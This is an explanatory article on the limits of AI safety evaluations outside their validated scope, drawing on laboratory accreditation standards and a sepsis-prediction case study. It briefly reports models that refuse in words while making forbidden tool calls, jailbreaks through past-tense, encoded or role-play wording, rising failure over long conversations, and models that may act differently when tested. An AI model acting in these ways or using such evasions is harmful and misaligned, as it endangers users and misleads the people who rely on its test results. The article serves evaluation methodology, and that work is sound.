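# How far AI safety assessments can be trusted outside the domain where their methods were validated

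## What a safety assessment claims, and who makes it

A safety assessment of an AI system is a documented judgement, based on tests or other evidence, about how dangerous the system is or how it will behave. AI companies use these assessments to decide whether to release a new model, and publish them at release, usually in a long report called a system card. Regulators and customers also rely on them. Most of the systems assessed are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then answer questions. Many now also work as agents, which are given a goal and carry out a long series of steps by themselves, using tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system.

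Every safety assessment depends on a method that was checked on particular tasks and systems, under particular conditions, and the published conclusion often goes beyond them. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, called it "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test. The difficulty is working out how far a given result applies. Mallen did not think the results were worthless, and few people in the field do.

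### From a test result to a claim

Evaluators use several kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a system can do, such as find a flaw in a piece of software or answer graduate-level questions in biology. Some of these are human uplift studies, which compare people who have the AI's help with people who have only other tools, such as internet search. Behaviour tests, or propensity evaluations, examine what a system tends to do, such as whether it lies or takes actions nobody assigned to it. In safeguard tests, also known as red-teaming, testers try to get past the refusals and filters that should block misuse. Reviews of company practice examine the developer's own safety procedures. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), treats most of these as separate disciplines,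 each with its own methodological problems.

Suppose a company tests a model's safeguards by sending it 300 harmful requests, in English, one at a time, and the model declines them all. The company writes in its system card that the model declines harmful requests. This claim is broader than the result, because it describes how the model tends to behave, while the test recorded only 300 answers. A bank then reads the system card and connects the model to its customer records and payment system, where it will work for hours at a stretch for customers who write in several languages. Although nobody has lied and the wording has barely changed, the bank now believes that its agent will not do harmful things.

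*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to break down such chains by asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 science questions on which experts with doctorates score only 65%. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives weaker support to a claim about specialised science in general, since the set contains no medicine, engineering or open-ended questions. It gives hardly any support to a claim about "graduate-level reasoning".

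An added difficulty is that safety claims often assert that something is absent. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) arguing that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers objected that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim concerned the absence of dangerous abilities inside the model. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that directly testing whether a model can help cause mass harm would itself be dangerous, so evaluators measure a proxy, something that stands in for what they want to know. They then need separate evidence that the proxy is a good one.

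### What it means to validate a method

Validating a method means gathering evidence that it is fit for a particular intended use. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, ties validation to a "specific intended use or application", and testing laboratories work under formal requirements that follow from this. A method's validated domain is the set of tasks, populations, systems and conditions for which someone has shown that it gives correct results. For the 300 requests, that domain is at most single harmful requests, in English, to this model, in a chat window.

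Even inside that domain, a test may not measure the property in its title. Construct validity is the degree to which it does. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined this for HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that scores models on several sets of prompts. Four of the sets could plausibly measure the same property, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, meaning that nearly every model passed nearly every item, so the scores no longer distinguished between models. Scores on the fourth, HarmBench, still varied somewhat, with an average pass rate of 67%.

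The researchers then borrowed a technique from the study of school exams that uses a candidate's ability and an item's difficulty to predict whether the candidate will pass the item. If refusal were a single property, one ability score per model should predict the passes and failures about as well as several scores. But a version with three abilities (for direct requests, for requests inside a longer scenario, and for requests to reproduce copyrighted text) predicted held-back results from 81 models clearly better, with an error score of 0.258 against 0.322 for the best single-ability version. A quarter of HarmBench's items are about copyright, so a model can improve its standing on "harmful refusal" by declining to reproduce protected text, which the item bank was probably not intended to reward.

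External validity is the degree to which a result holds for settings, people or systems beyond those tested. The bank's agent differs from the chat test in languages, tools and task length, and researchers have measured how each of these can affect refusal rates.

Studies differ on how much safety results worsen outside English. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller drop. Government institutes jointly tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages and found every language within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Both findings may well be right, since the languages, models and scoring differed. But an assessor who has only the English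 score cannot tell which drop the bank should expect.

Tools make a larger difference, at least in some models. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote several versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model that could call tools such as a wire transfer or a patient-record search. They then measured how often each model made an unsafe tool call on the harmful requests it had refused in chat. The rate ranged from 10% to 52% across five models. A model's refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict this rate. Qwen3-14B refused 75% of harmful requests in chat and acted unsafely on 52% of those, while Llama-3.1-70B refused 76% and acted unsafely on 23%. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but mostly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

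The study looked only at single calls by fairly small models, and its tool prompts named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. But the effect also appears in stronger models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that all of them sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call in the same exchange. They counted 219 such cases even in runs where the model was instructed to check that each action was authorised.

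Short tests can also miss failures that appear in longer conversations. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models against a simulated hostile user who adapted to each reply, in conversations averaging about 15 turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 did something prohibited in 12% of runs when the test stopped after one turn, and in 41% over the full conversation. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 0% to 2%. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found failures even without a hostile user. When agents were given ordinary, harmless work, GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule from many turns earlier at a rate of 11.5%.

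The gap between the chat test and the agent can be wide or narrow. It looks narrow for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers know this only because they ran the longer test. One modest remedy is for assessors to state the domain their assessment covers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes requiring research papers to include a scope statement that covers the system version tested, the test environment, the monitoring and filtering in place, and the remaining uncertainty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers also state what evidence would extend their findings to other people, tasks and organisations.

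### Three conditions for generalising from a test

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for a safety test. Statistical sufficiency requires enough trials to distinguish a real signal from luck. Distributional validity requires test inputs that represent those the system will receive in use. Structural generalization requires the good behaviour to extend beyond the particular items tested, so that a pass reflects a lasting property of the system.

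Statistical sufficiency is the one that yields to arithmetic. Suppose the model fails on a share *p* of all requests of a certain kind, and the tester draws *n* of them independently. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A tester who sees no failures in *n* independent trials wants to know how large the failure rate *p* could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would have produced no failures less than 5% of the time. The probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

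With 300 clean trials, the bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. That is a real finding, but a weaker one than "the model declines harmful requests". A service that receives a million such requests could have 10,000 failures without contradicting the test. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

Kaur's own conclusion about benchmarks is fairly favourable. Suppose a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time. If it passes all 520 prompts in a test the size of the widely used AdvBench set, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Tests of this size are informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones, which include most of the catastrophes that people worry about.

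The bound also assumes independent trials, which tests rarely provide because their writers tend to paraphrase a few dozen ideas. If the 300 requests are 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and answers to the same idea correlate even weakly (at 0.1), the standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 requests then carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. The test also bounds failures per request, while the bank cares about failures per working session. If an agent makes 100 independent decisions in a session and has a 1% chance of failing at each, it will fail at least once in about 63% of its sessions.

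All of this holds only for the population that the tester sampled. None of the 300 requests gave the model access to a payment tool, so the failure rate with the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Testing more English chat prompts would not narrow that range. Kaur makes the general point that a failure may occur only on inputs that are almost absent from the test but very common in use, so a clean result limits the failure rate in use only if some further argument links the two.

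Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. Benchmarks full of attacks should differ from ordinary users' queries, though. Kaur could not check whether they resemble real attacks, since no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

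Structural generalization can fail even where the sampling is good. Researchers have got models to answer requests they normally refuse by putting the request in the past tense, encoding it, or framing it as role-play. A model that has learned to refuse particular wordings will pass any test that uses them. The problem gets worse once a test is public and its items end up in training data. Another form of the problem arises when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

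### Who makes the assessment

In the language of standards, a developer's assessment of its own system is a first-party assessment. A third-party assessment comes from a body that neither built the system nor belongs to the company that did, such as a government institute, a nonprofit, a university group or a commercial firm. ISO/IEC defines these terms more strictly than people in AI usually do. Under its definitions, an outside consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under the developer's control is still carrying out a first-party assessment.

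*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, on benchmarks of all kinds and not only safety tests. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Developers were also worse than others at reporting the settings another team would need to repeat the test.

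An outside assessor is not automatically a better one, because being outside settles only the question of independence, not competence or impartiality. Competence is a demonstrated ability to apply a given method to a given kind of system and interpret the results. Like a method, it has a domain, so a laboratory that is expert in testing biological knowledge may not know how to test an agent that writes software. Impartiality is objectivity in carrying out and reporting the assessment, with conflicts of interest absent or resolved. Independence is freedom from ownership, payment, employment or other ties that would give the assessed company influence over the assessor.

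An assessor can have any one of three qualities, competence, independence and impartiality, without the others. An engineer on the developer's own safety team may know the model better than anyone else and report bad news readily, but she isn't independent, because her employer can dismiss her. An accounting firm with no stake in AI may be independent but unable to tell a good refusal test from a bad one. A rival company's researchers would be competent and independent of the developer, but they may not be impartial.

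Real assessors tend to fall in between. METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, has the skills and takes no direct payment from AI companies. But according to NPR, it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal ties to people who work there. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that such ties are hard to avoid because the field is small and people with the right expertise will probably have met during their careers. A company can also influence an assessment through the time it allows. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, and narrowed its assessment. According to a voluntary standard in the field,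 an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

Any safety assessment raises three questions. Does the method work for the system and setting that the claim is about? Was the assessor competent in that setting? Who could influence the result through money, employment, access or control over what gets published? Answering one of these does not answer the others. If a skilled, honest and wholly independent laboratory repeats the 300 English requests, it will probably get 300 refusals again, but it will know no more than the company did about how the bank's agent behaves in its third hour with access to the payment system.

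## The laboratory rule for using a test outside its scope

Testing laboratories in older fields have a written rule for using a method in a setting where nobody has checked it. It appears in ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), which customers and regulators use to judge whether a laboratory is competent. Clause 7.2.2 requires a laboratory to validate non-standard methods, methods it developed itself, and "standard methods used outside their intended scope or otherwise modified" (wording as reproduced in *A011*, a guide from Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS).

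The standard illustrates validation with the example of measuring nitrogen. A laboratory may have a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that has worked for years. If a hospital wants the nitrogen in blood serum measured, the laboratory must first validate the procedure for serum, because serum contains proteins and salts that may distort the reading.

European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, addresses this in *Question on ISO/IEC 17025:2017 7.2.2.1*. If a laboratory applies a standard method for water to fuels or salted peanuts, it can no longer call it the standard method. It has to describe it as an in-house method "adapted from" or "based on" the standard. By the same convention, a company that ran a published chatbot test on an agent would have to say that it had used an adapted test, and show separately that the adaptation worked.

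A laboratory that uses a standard method as written has a lighter duty, called verification, which is to show that it can achieve the performance the method's publisher reported. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) sorts the common cases into categories that carry over to AI testing fairly easily.

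| Method, in the Canadian guidance | What the laboratory must do | Nearest equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, used as written | Verify | An agreed standard test of AI safety (hardly any exist) |
| Standard method on different samples or under different conditions | Validate, to an extent that depends on the risk | A refusal test moved to another language |
| Method from the scientific literature, with or without performance data | Validate | A benchmark from a research paper |
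| Method developed in-house | Validate | A developer's private test |
| Validated method with new equipment or staff | Verify | The same test on new testing software |
| Ad hoc or special analysis | Validate as far as circumstances allow | A few days of testing before a release |

Most AI safety tests in use come from research papers, so they fall under the third row. A laboratory following this rule would have to validate them itself, even for the chatbots they were designed to test.

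### How a laboratory validates a method

IAEA's *Method validation*, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency, lists five techniques, which a laboratory can use singly or together.

One way to check a method is to test a reference material, a sample whose composition the laboratory knows from another source. If the sample contains 10 milligrams of nitrogen per litre and the method repeatedly gives 8, the method has a bias. When no reference material exists, chemists often "spike" a blank by adding a known amount of the substance to a clean sample, then check how much of it the method recovers. The Standards Council of Canada warns that reference materials can understate the variation in real samples, and that blanks must resemble the samples customers send in.

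Another technique is to run the new method alongside a validated one and measure the difference. A third is comparison between laboratories, in which several test the same or similar items under conditions fixed in advance. It is a proficiency test when the organisers use it to grade the participants. AI has a few similar exercises. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise in which government institutes tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity. Its purpose was to develop shared methods, not to grade the institutes. Somebody should probably grade them too, because Reuel and colleagues found that published figures for the same measure differed noticeably about half the time.

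Robustness testing, which chemists also call ruggedness testing, means deliberately varying conditions that should not affect the result, such as the room temperature or the operator. For a language model, these would include the wording of the instructions and the company that hosts the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the same model may have materially different capabilities on different hosts, and that answers vary between runs even when the tester sets the randomness to zero.

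The last technique is to work out the uncertainty of the result. A laboratory also needs a decision rule, which sets how it accounts for that uncertainty when it declares a pass or a fail. In the test of 300 English requests, the model failed none, but the upper bound on its failure rate was about 1.9% after allowing for repeated ideas. If the bank tolerates a failure rate of up to 1%, two laboratories with the same data could reach different verdicts, because the model passes under a rule based on the observed rate and fails under a rule based on the upper bound.

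OLAS accredits an in-house method only if the laboratory has completed the validation by the time of the audit. According to *Requirements in Section 7.2* (2023), slides from the accreditation body PJLA, a laboratory may depart from a method only if it documents, justifies and authorises the departure and the customer accepts it. The bank in the example had no chance to accept or refuse a departure, because it took the chat result from a system card and made the departure itself without noticing.

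### Who may run the test, and who may interpret it

Under clause 4.1 of the ISO/IEC standard, a laboratory must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its impartiality. It must keep looking for risks from its ownership, finances, contracts, shared resources and employees' relationships, and be able to show how it removes or reduces each one. The laboratory doesn't have to be independent, because the standard applies to any organisation that does laboratory work and treats a relationship as a problem only if it threatens objectivity. An AI developer's own testing team could therefore qualify in principle. The European Union's AI rules and AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves, have their own provisions on independence.

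Clause 6.2 covers staff. For each job that affects results, the laboratory must write down the education, training, knowledge and experience it requires, check that people have them, and authorise people for particular tasks. Authorisation to run a test does not include authorisation to validate a method or interpret a result, because these are separate tasks.

Clause 7.8.7 covers opinions and interpretations. Only authorised staff may issue them, and the laboratory must record the basis for each one, label it as an opinion or interpretation, and base it on results from the tested item. For example, "the model answered none of the 300 requests" is a result, while "the model is suitable for use in a bank" is an opinion. A laboratory that had only the results from those 300 requests would struggle to record a basis for that opinion.

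Accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that the laboratory meets all this. *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, from the American accreditation body IAS, describes it as recognition of competence to perform specific tests, which the accreditor lists in a scope of accreditation. The scope can be narrow. Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU* describes a laboratory that the French national body accredited in 2026. The laboratory's scope covers testing whether face and fingerprint systems can detect fakes, but it covers general recognition performance only for faces. A customer who wants to know how often a fingerprint reader misidentifies people would need to check another laboratory's scope or ask this one to extend its own.

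### Inspectors, certifiers and auditors

Laboratories report measurements. Other standards cover bodies that do different work, and people outside the field easily confuse them.

ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies. An inspector examines a particular item, such as the lift in one building, and judges whether it meets the requirements, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. ISO/IEC 17065 is for bodies that certify products. A certifier gathers test results and other evidence about a product, and someone who took no part in the evaluation decides whether to grant the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that audit AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation governs its AI. The auditors assess these systems against ISO/IEC 42001.

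For the bank, a laboratory could report how often the agent made an unauthorised payment in a set of test sessions. An inspector could examine the agent as the bank has installed it. A product certifier could confirm that the agent meets a published specification, if one existed. A management-system auditor could confirm that the bank has a procedure for approving new agents and follows it.

That last finding has some value, since organisations with good procedures probably catch more problems. But an auditor can reach it without sending a prompt to any model, and the certificate can remain valid when the organisation replaces its model. Descriptions of these certificates tend to blur the difference between auditing procedures and testing models. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reports that the British accreditor UKAS had approved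 the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It describes the standard as a framework for governing AI and adds "ensuring systems are safe", which no audit of procedures can establish. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that in October 2026 BSI launched a test of finished language-model applications as a service separate from its certification. The test can measure things such as factual consistency and toxicity.

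### A scope statement for an AI laboratory

Suppose an invented laboratory wanted accreditation for the chat test of 300 requests. Its scope statement might look like this.

| Element | Scope |
|---|---|
| Property measured | Share of harmful requests to which the model gives a usable answer |
| Item tested | One named version of a text-only chat model, with the developer's usual filters switched on |
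| Inputs | 300 single requests in English, made up of 30 ideas in ten wordings each |
| Scoring | An AI model scores each answer; two trained people rescore a random sample |
| Reported result | Number of failures, with a 95% upper bound that allows for the repeated ideas |
| Decision rule | The model passes if the upper bound is below the customer's limit |
| Outside the scope | Other languages, tools, images, conversations of more than one turn, persistent attackers |

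The bank now asks the laboratory to test its agent, which will serve customers in Indonesian and can make payments. Nearly every row changes. Before it could add this work to its scope, the laboratory would need:

1. A new definition of failure, based on what the agent does. Cartagena and Teixeira found models that refused in words while making the forbidden call, so the scorer has to read the record of actions as well as the text.
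2. Requests written by fluent Indonesian speakers who know the local forms of fraud, with a second group confirming that they are natural and that their harmful meaning is clear. A translation of the English set may lose either.
3. Test sessions that match the bank's in length, tools and permissions, and evidence that they match.
4. A set of sessions with known failures, to measure how many the scorer catches in Indonesian.
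5. A comparison with a slower method, such as experts reading the complete record of a sample of sessions.
6. Results from a second laboratory that ran the same test on the same agent.
7. Results with reworded instructions, renamed tools and different simulated customers.
8. An estimate of uncertainty per session, since one session can contain hundreds of decisions.
9. Staff who read Indonesian and staff who understand payment systems, with authorisation to interpret these results.

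The laboratory also has to check the language and the tools together. Having a valid test of Indonesian chat and a valid test of an English-speaking agent would not give it a valid test of an Indonesian-speaking agent, because the scorer or the agent might go wrong only when Indonesian and tool use are combined.

A little arithmetic shows why the fourth item matters. Let *p* be the true share of sessions with a failure, *s* the share of those failures that the scorer catches, and *f* the share of clean sessions that it wrongly flags. The measured failure rate is then

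*m* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose the agent fails in 5% of sessions in both languages, and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of clean sessions in both. If the scorer catches 90% of failures in English, the laboratory will measure a failure rate of about 5.5%. If it catches only 60% in Indonesian, the laboratory will measure about 4%. The agent will look safer in Indonesian although it fails equally often in both languages, and testing more sessions won't correct this.

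If the laboratory knows *s* and *f*, it can calculate the true rate. To measure a catch rate of about 90% to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 140 known failures. At a failure rate of 5%, people would have to read about 2,800 sessions to find that many. It takes less work to use the chemist's spike, which here means writing unsafe actions into otherwise ordinary sessions and counting how many the scorer finds. The laboratory would still want some real failures for comparison, because invented ones may be more obvious and could make the measured catch rate too high.

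All this would take weeks at least, and the bank may not want to wait. The Canadian guidance has a category for such cases, the special analysis with limited validation, which would let the laboratory run the adapted test at once if it told the bank how little of the list it had completed.

### How well the analogy holds

Chemists often lack reference materials too, according to the Canadian guidance, so I would not put much weight on a shortage of them as an objection.

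Evaluators could also plant a known fault themselves, for instance by training a model to reveal a customer's balance in one session out of 50 and checking whether a test measures a rate of about 2%. The planted fault might be cruder than a natural one, which is a familiar problem with spiked samples.

A harder problem is that a safety score may have no true value to recover. A litre of water contains a definite amount of nitrogen, but whether an answer is "harmful" depends partly on a definition that people choose, and competent raters disagree. Stewart and colleagues found that "harmful refusal" behaves like at least three separate abilities, in which case a single score does not measure any one quantity. The problem is much smaller for some agent actions. An agent either sent money without approval or didn't, and the payment system has a record. Laboratory practice therefore seems to suit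 claims about particular actions better than claims about broad traits such as harmlessness.

AI models also change faster than standards bodies work. In laboratory terms, a model is the sample, so a result for one version doesn't cover the next. If the new version also works differently, for example by reasoning at length before it answers, it may be a new type of sample, and the method would need to be validated again. ETRI, a Korean research institute, spent more than five years on an international standard that gives an overview of AI system testing. Unlike a sample of water, some models can also behave differently because they are being tested.

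Standards would be useful even if not all of these problems were solved. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarks and red-teaming of generative AI, and argues that it would make results easier to reproduce and compare. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may only run public test sets or generic attack prompts against a client's system. He considered this a useful start but not enough, because a proper test has to fit the application's tools, data and threats. Leung's firm sells such tailored tests, but the studies of languages and tools also support his view. If a laboratory had to publish its scope, it could not easily pass off a generic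 test as a tailored one.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, object to the comparison itself. They argue that a technical standard gets its authority from experts in the subject, and often the people it affects, deliberating until they reach some agreement. Other industries then evaluate products against that standard, whereas in AI the evaluations come first and take the standard's place. Companies often write these evaluations, and they can pick the ones that suit them because there are many to choose from and little agreement on which are appropriate. When companies and officials describe these tests in the language of standards, the tests seem neutral and their makers start to look like experts on child safety or elections.

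One of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that the science of testing AI was far less developed than that of testing cars and aeroplanes and called for funding to improve it. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and giving technical experts the central role in it. Even if they are right, his factual point that AI testing is immature still holds, and they largely agree with it.

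They want agreed standards to come before evaluations, and they want experts in each kind of harm, and the public, to help write them. But they doubt that making AI evaluations more like standards would solve the problem by itself. ISO/IEC 17025 partly supports their doubt. It covers whether a laboratory can run a test properly, but not whether the test is worth running or how many failures are too many. An accredited laboratory could run a badly chosen test flawlessly, and its certificate would make the result more persuasive, at least to people who did not read the scope statement.

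### Accreditation and guidance in late 2026

In October 2026 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, accredited its first five firms to test the safety of AI applications: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. According to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), the accreditation lasts a year and covers specific testing competencies, so a firm may be qualified to test one type of AI system and not another.

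Under the terms of AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation checks each testing service that a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the regulator's starter kit for testing language-model applications. It also reviews the firm's finances and track record. It warns buyers that an assessment does not cover differences in deployment, connections to other companies' systems or later changes to the product, and that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe. The bank's difficulty clearly falls within those exclusions.

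No laboratory appears to hold ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for safety tests of language models. Several AI-related accreditations and schemes sound similar. A Korean laboratory added a standard for measuring machine-learning performance to its accredited scope in 2024, as The Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* reports, but that standard doesn't cover safety. NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) announces that a Polish facility with "AI" in its name was accredited for security tests of internet-connected consumer devices. CREST, a nonprofit for the cybersecurity industry, opened a scheme in August 2026 for firms that test the security of generative AI. The ten firms in Professional Security's *AI-enabled penetration testers accredited* (2026) hold a different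 CREST accreditation, for using AI in their ordinary security tests.

Governments have so far only issued guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first best-practice document, for third-party evaluators. Much of it resembles method validation. Evaluators should define what they want to measure before choosing a test, record why the test suits that purpose, and make test conditions as close to real use as is practical. If an AI model does the scoring, they should check its scores against human judgements on a representative sample. They should also set aside some questions, typically 20 to 30%, for the final result and use only the others to adjust the test. Otherwise they may tune the test to its own questions and misjudge what the model can do.

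These are recommendations, whereas a laboratory that breaks a requirement of ISO/IEC 17025 can lose its accreditation. The document also covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability, and leaves out red-teaming, tests of what a model tends to do, tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. It offers useful general advice to an evaluator who wants to use the chat test on the bank's agent, but no procedure for doing so. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members met in Seoul that month and plan to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

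## A sepsis alarm that did worse in a new hospital

Hospitals have already had a problem like the bank's, with a prediction tool called the Epic Sepsis Model. Its developer reported good accuracy, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers at one of them then found that it did much worse on their patients.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis.

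Epic Systems makes the health-record software that more than half of US hospitals use. Its sepsis model uses a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, an alarm prompts staff to consider sepsis. Epic developed the first version on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits).

Developers usually report the accuracy of such a score as an area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It summarises the model's performance across all possible thresholds and does not depend directly on how common sepsis is. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health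 System* (2019), an early test in five hospitals, also found the model moderately accurate, and better than the warning system those hospitals already had.

### The Michigan study

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis tool, meaning a test on patients from outside the organisations that supplied Epic's data. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), they found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

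The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

Most of the alarms were false, mainly because few patients had sepsis. The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it caught, was 33%. Patient Safety Solutions reports that its specificity, the share of other patients it did not flag, was 83%. In 1,000 stays at Michigan, about 66 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag 22 of them. It would also flag 17% of the other 934, or 159 people. Of the 181 alarms, 22, or 12%, would be correct.

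With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the share of other patients wrongly flagged and *p* for the share of patients who have sepsis, the general formula is

share of alarms that are right = (*s* × *p*) / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Because sepsis is uncommon, better sensitivity alone would not solve the problem. If the model had caught all 66 cases and wrongly flagged the same 159 people, 29% of its alarms would have been correct. If it kept its Michigan sensitivity and specificity in a hospital where 2% of patients had sepsis, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, although its AUC would be the same.

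The 12% figure also counts each hospital stay once, while staff may see several alarms for the same patient. If staff had reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

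### Why the accuracy fell

The Michigan study differed from Epic's in both its patients and its definition of sepsis, so it can't show how much each difference contributed to the model's worse performance. Three later studies come closer to separating the causes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions to the same patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied one definition in four health systems. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, varied which of the model's scores they counted.

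| What varied | What stayed the same | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of sepsis (Dutta and colleagues) | Version 2 of the model, nine hospitals in one system | 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 |
| Health system (Wong and colleagues) | Version 1, one definition | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Scores counted (Kamran and colleagues) | Version 1, Michigan patients, one definition | 0.47, 0.62 and 0.87 |

Epic had trained the first version on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing varies between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, so the model learned to predict the cases they had recognised. But he said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. In the 198,494 encounters that Dutta and colleagues studied, 2,366 cases met one official definition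 of sepsis and 5,832 met another. They also cite a 2023 study that used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and obtained an AUC of 0.83 for the first version, the top of Epic's range.

The model's performance also depends on a hospital's patients. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. This would put a large academic hospital like Michigan's at a disadvantage. Hospitals also differ in how quickly they order and run tests, so patients don't explain all of the variation in the model's performance.

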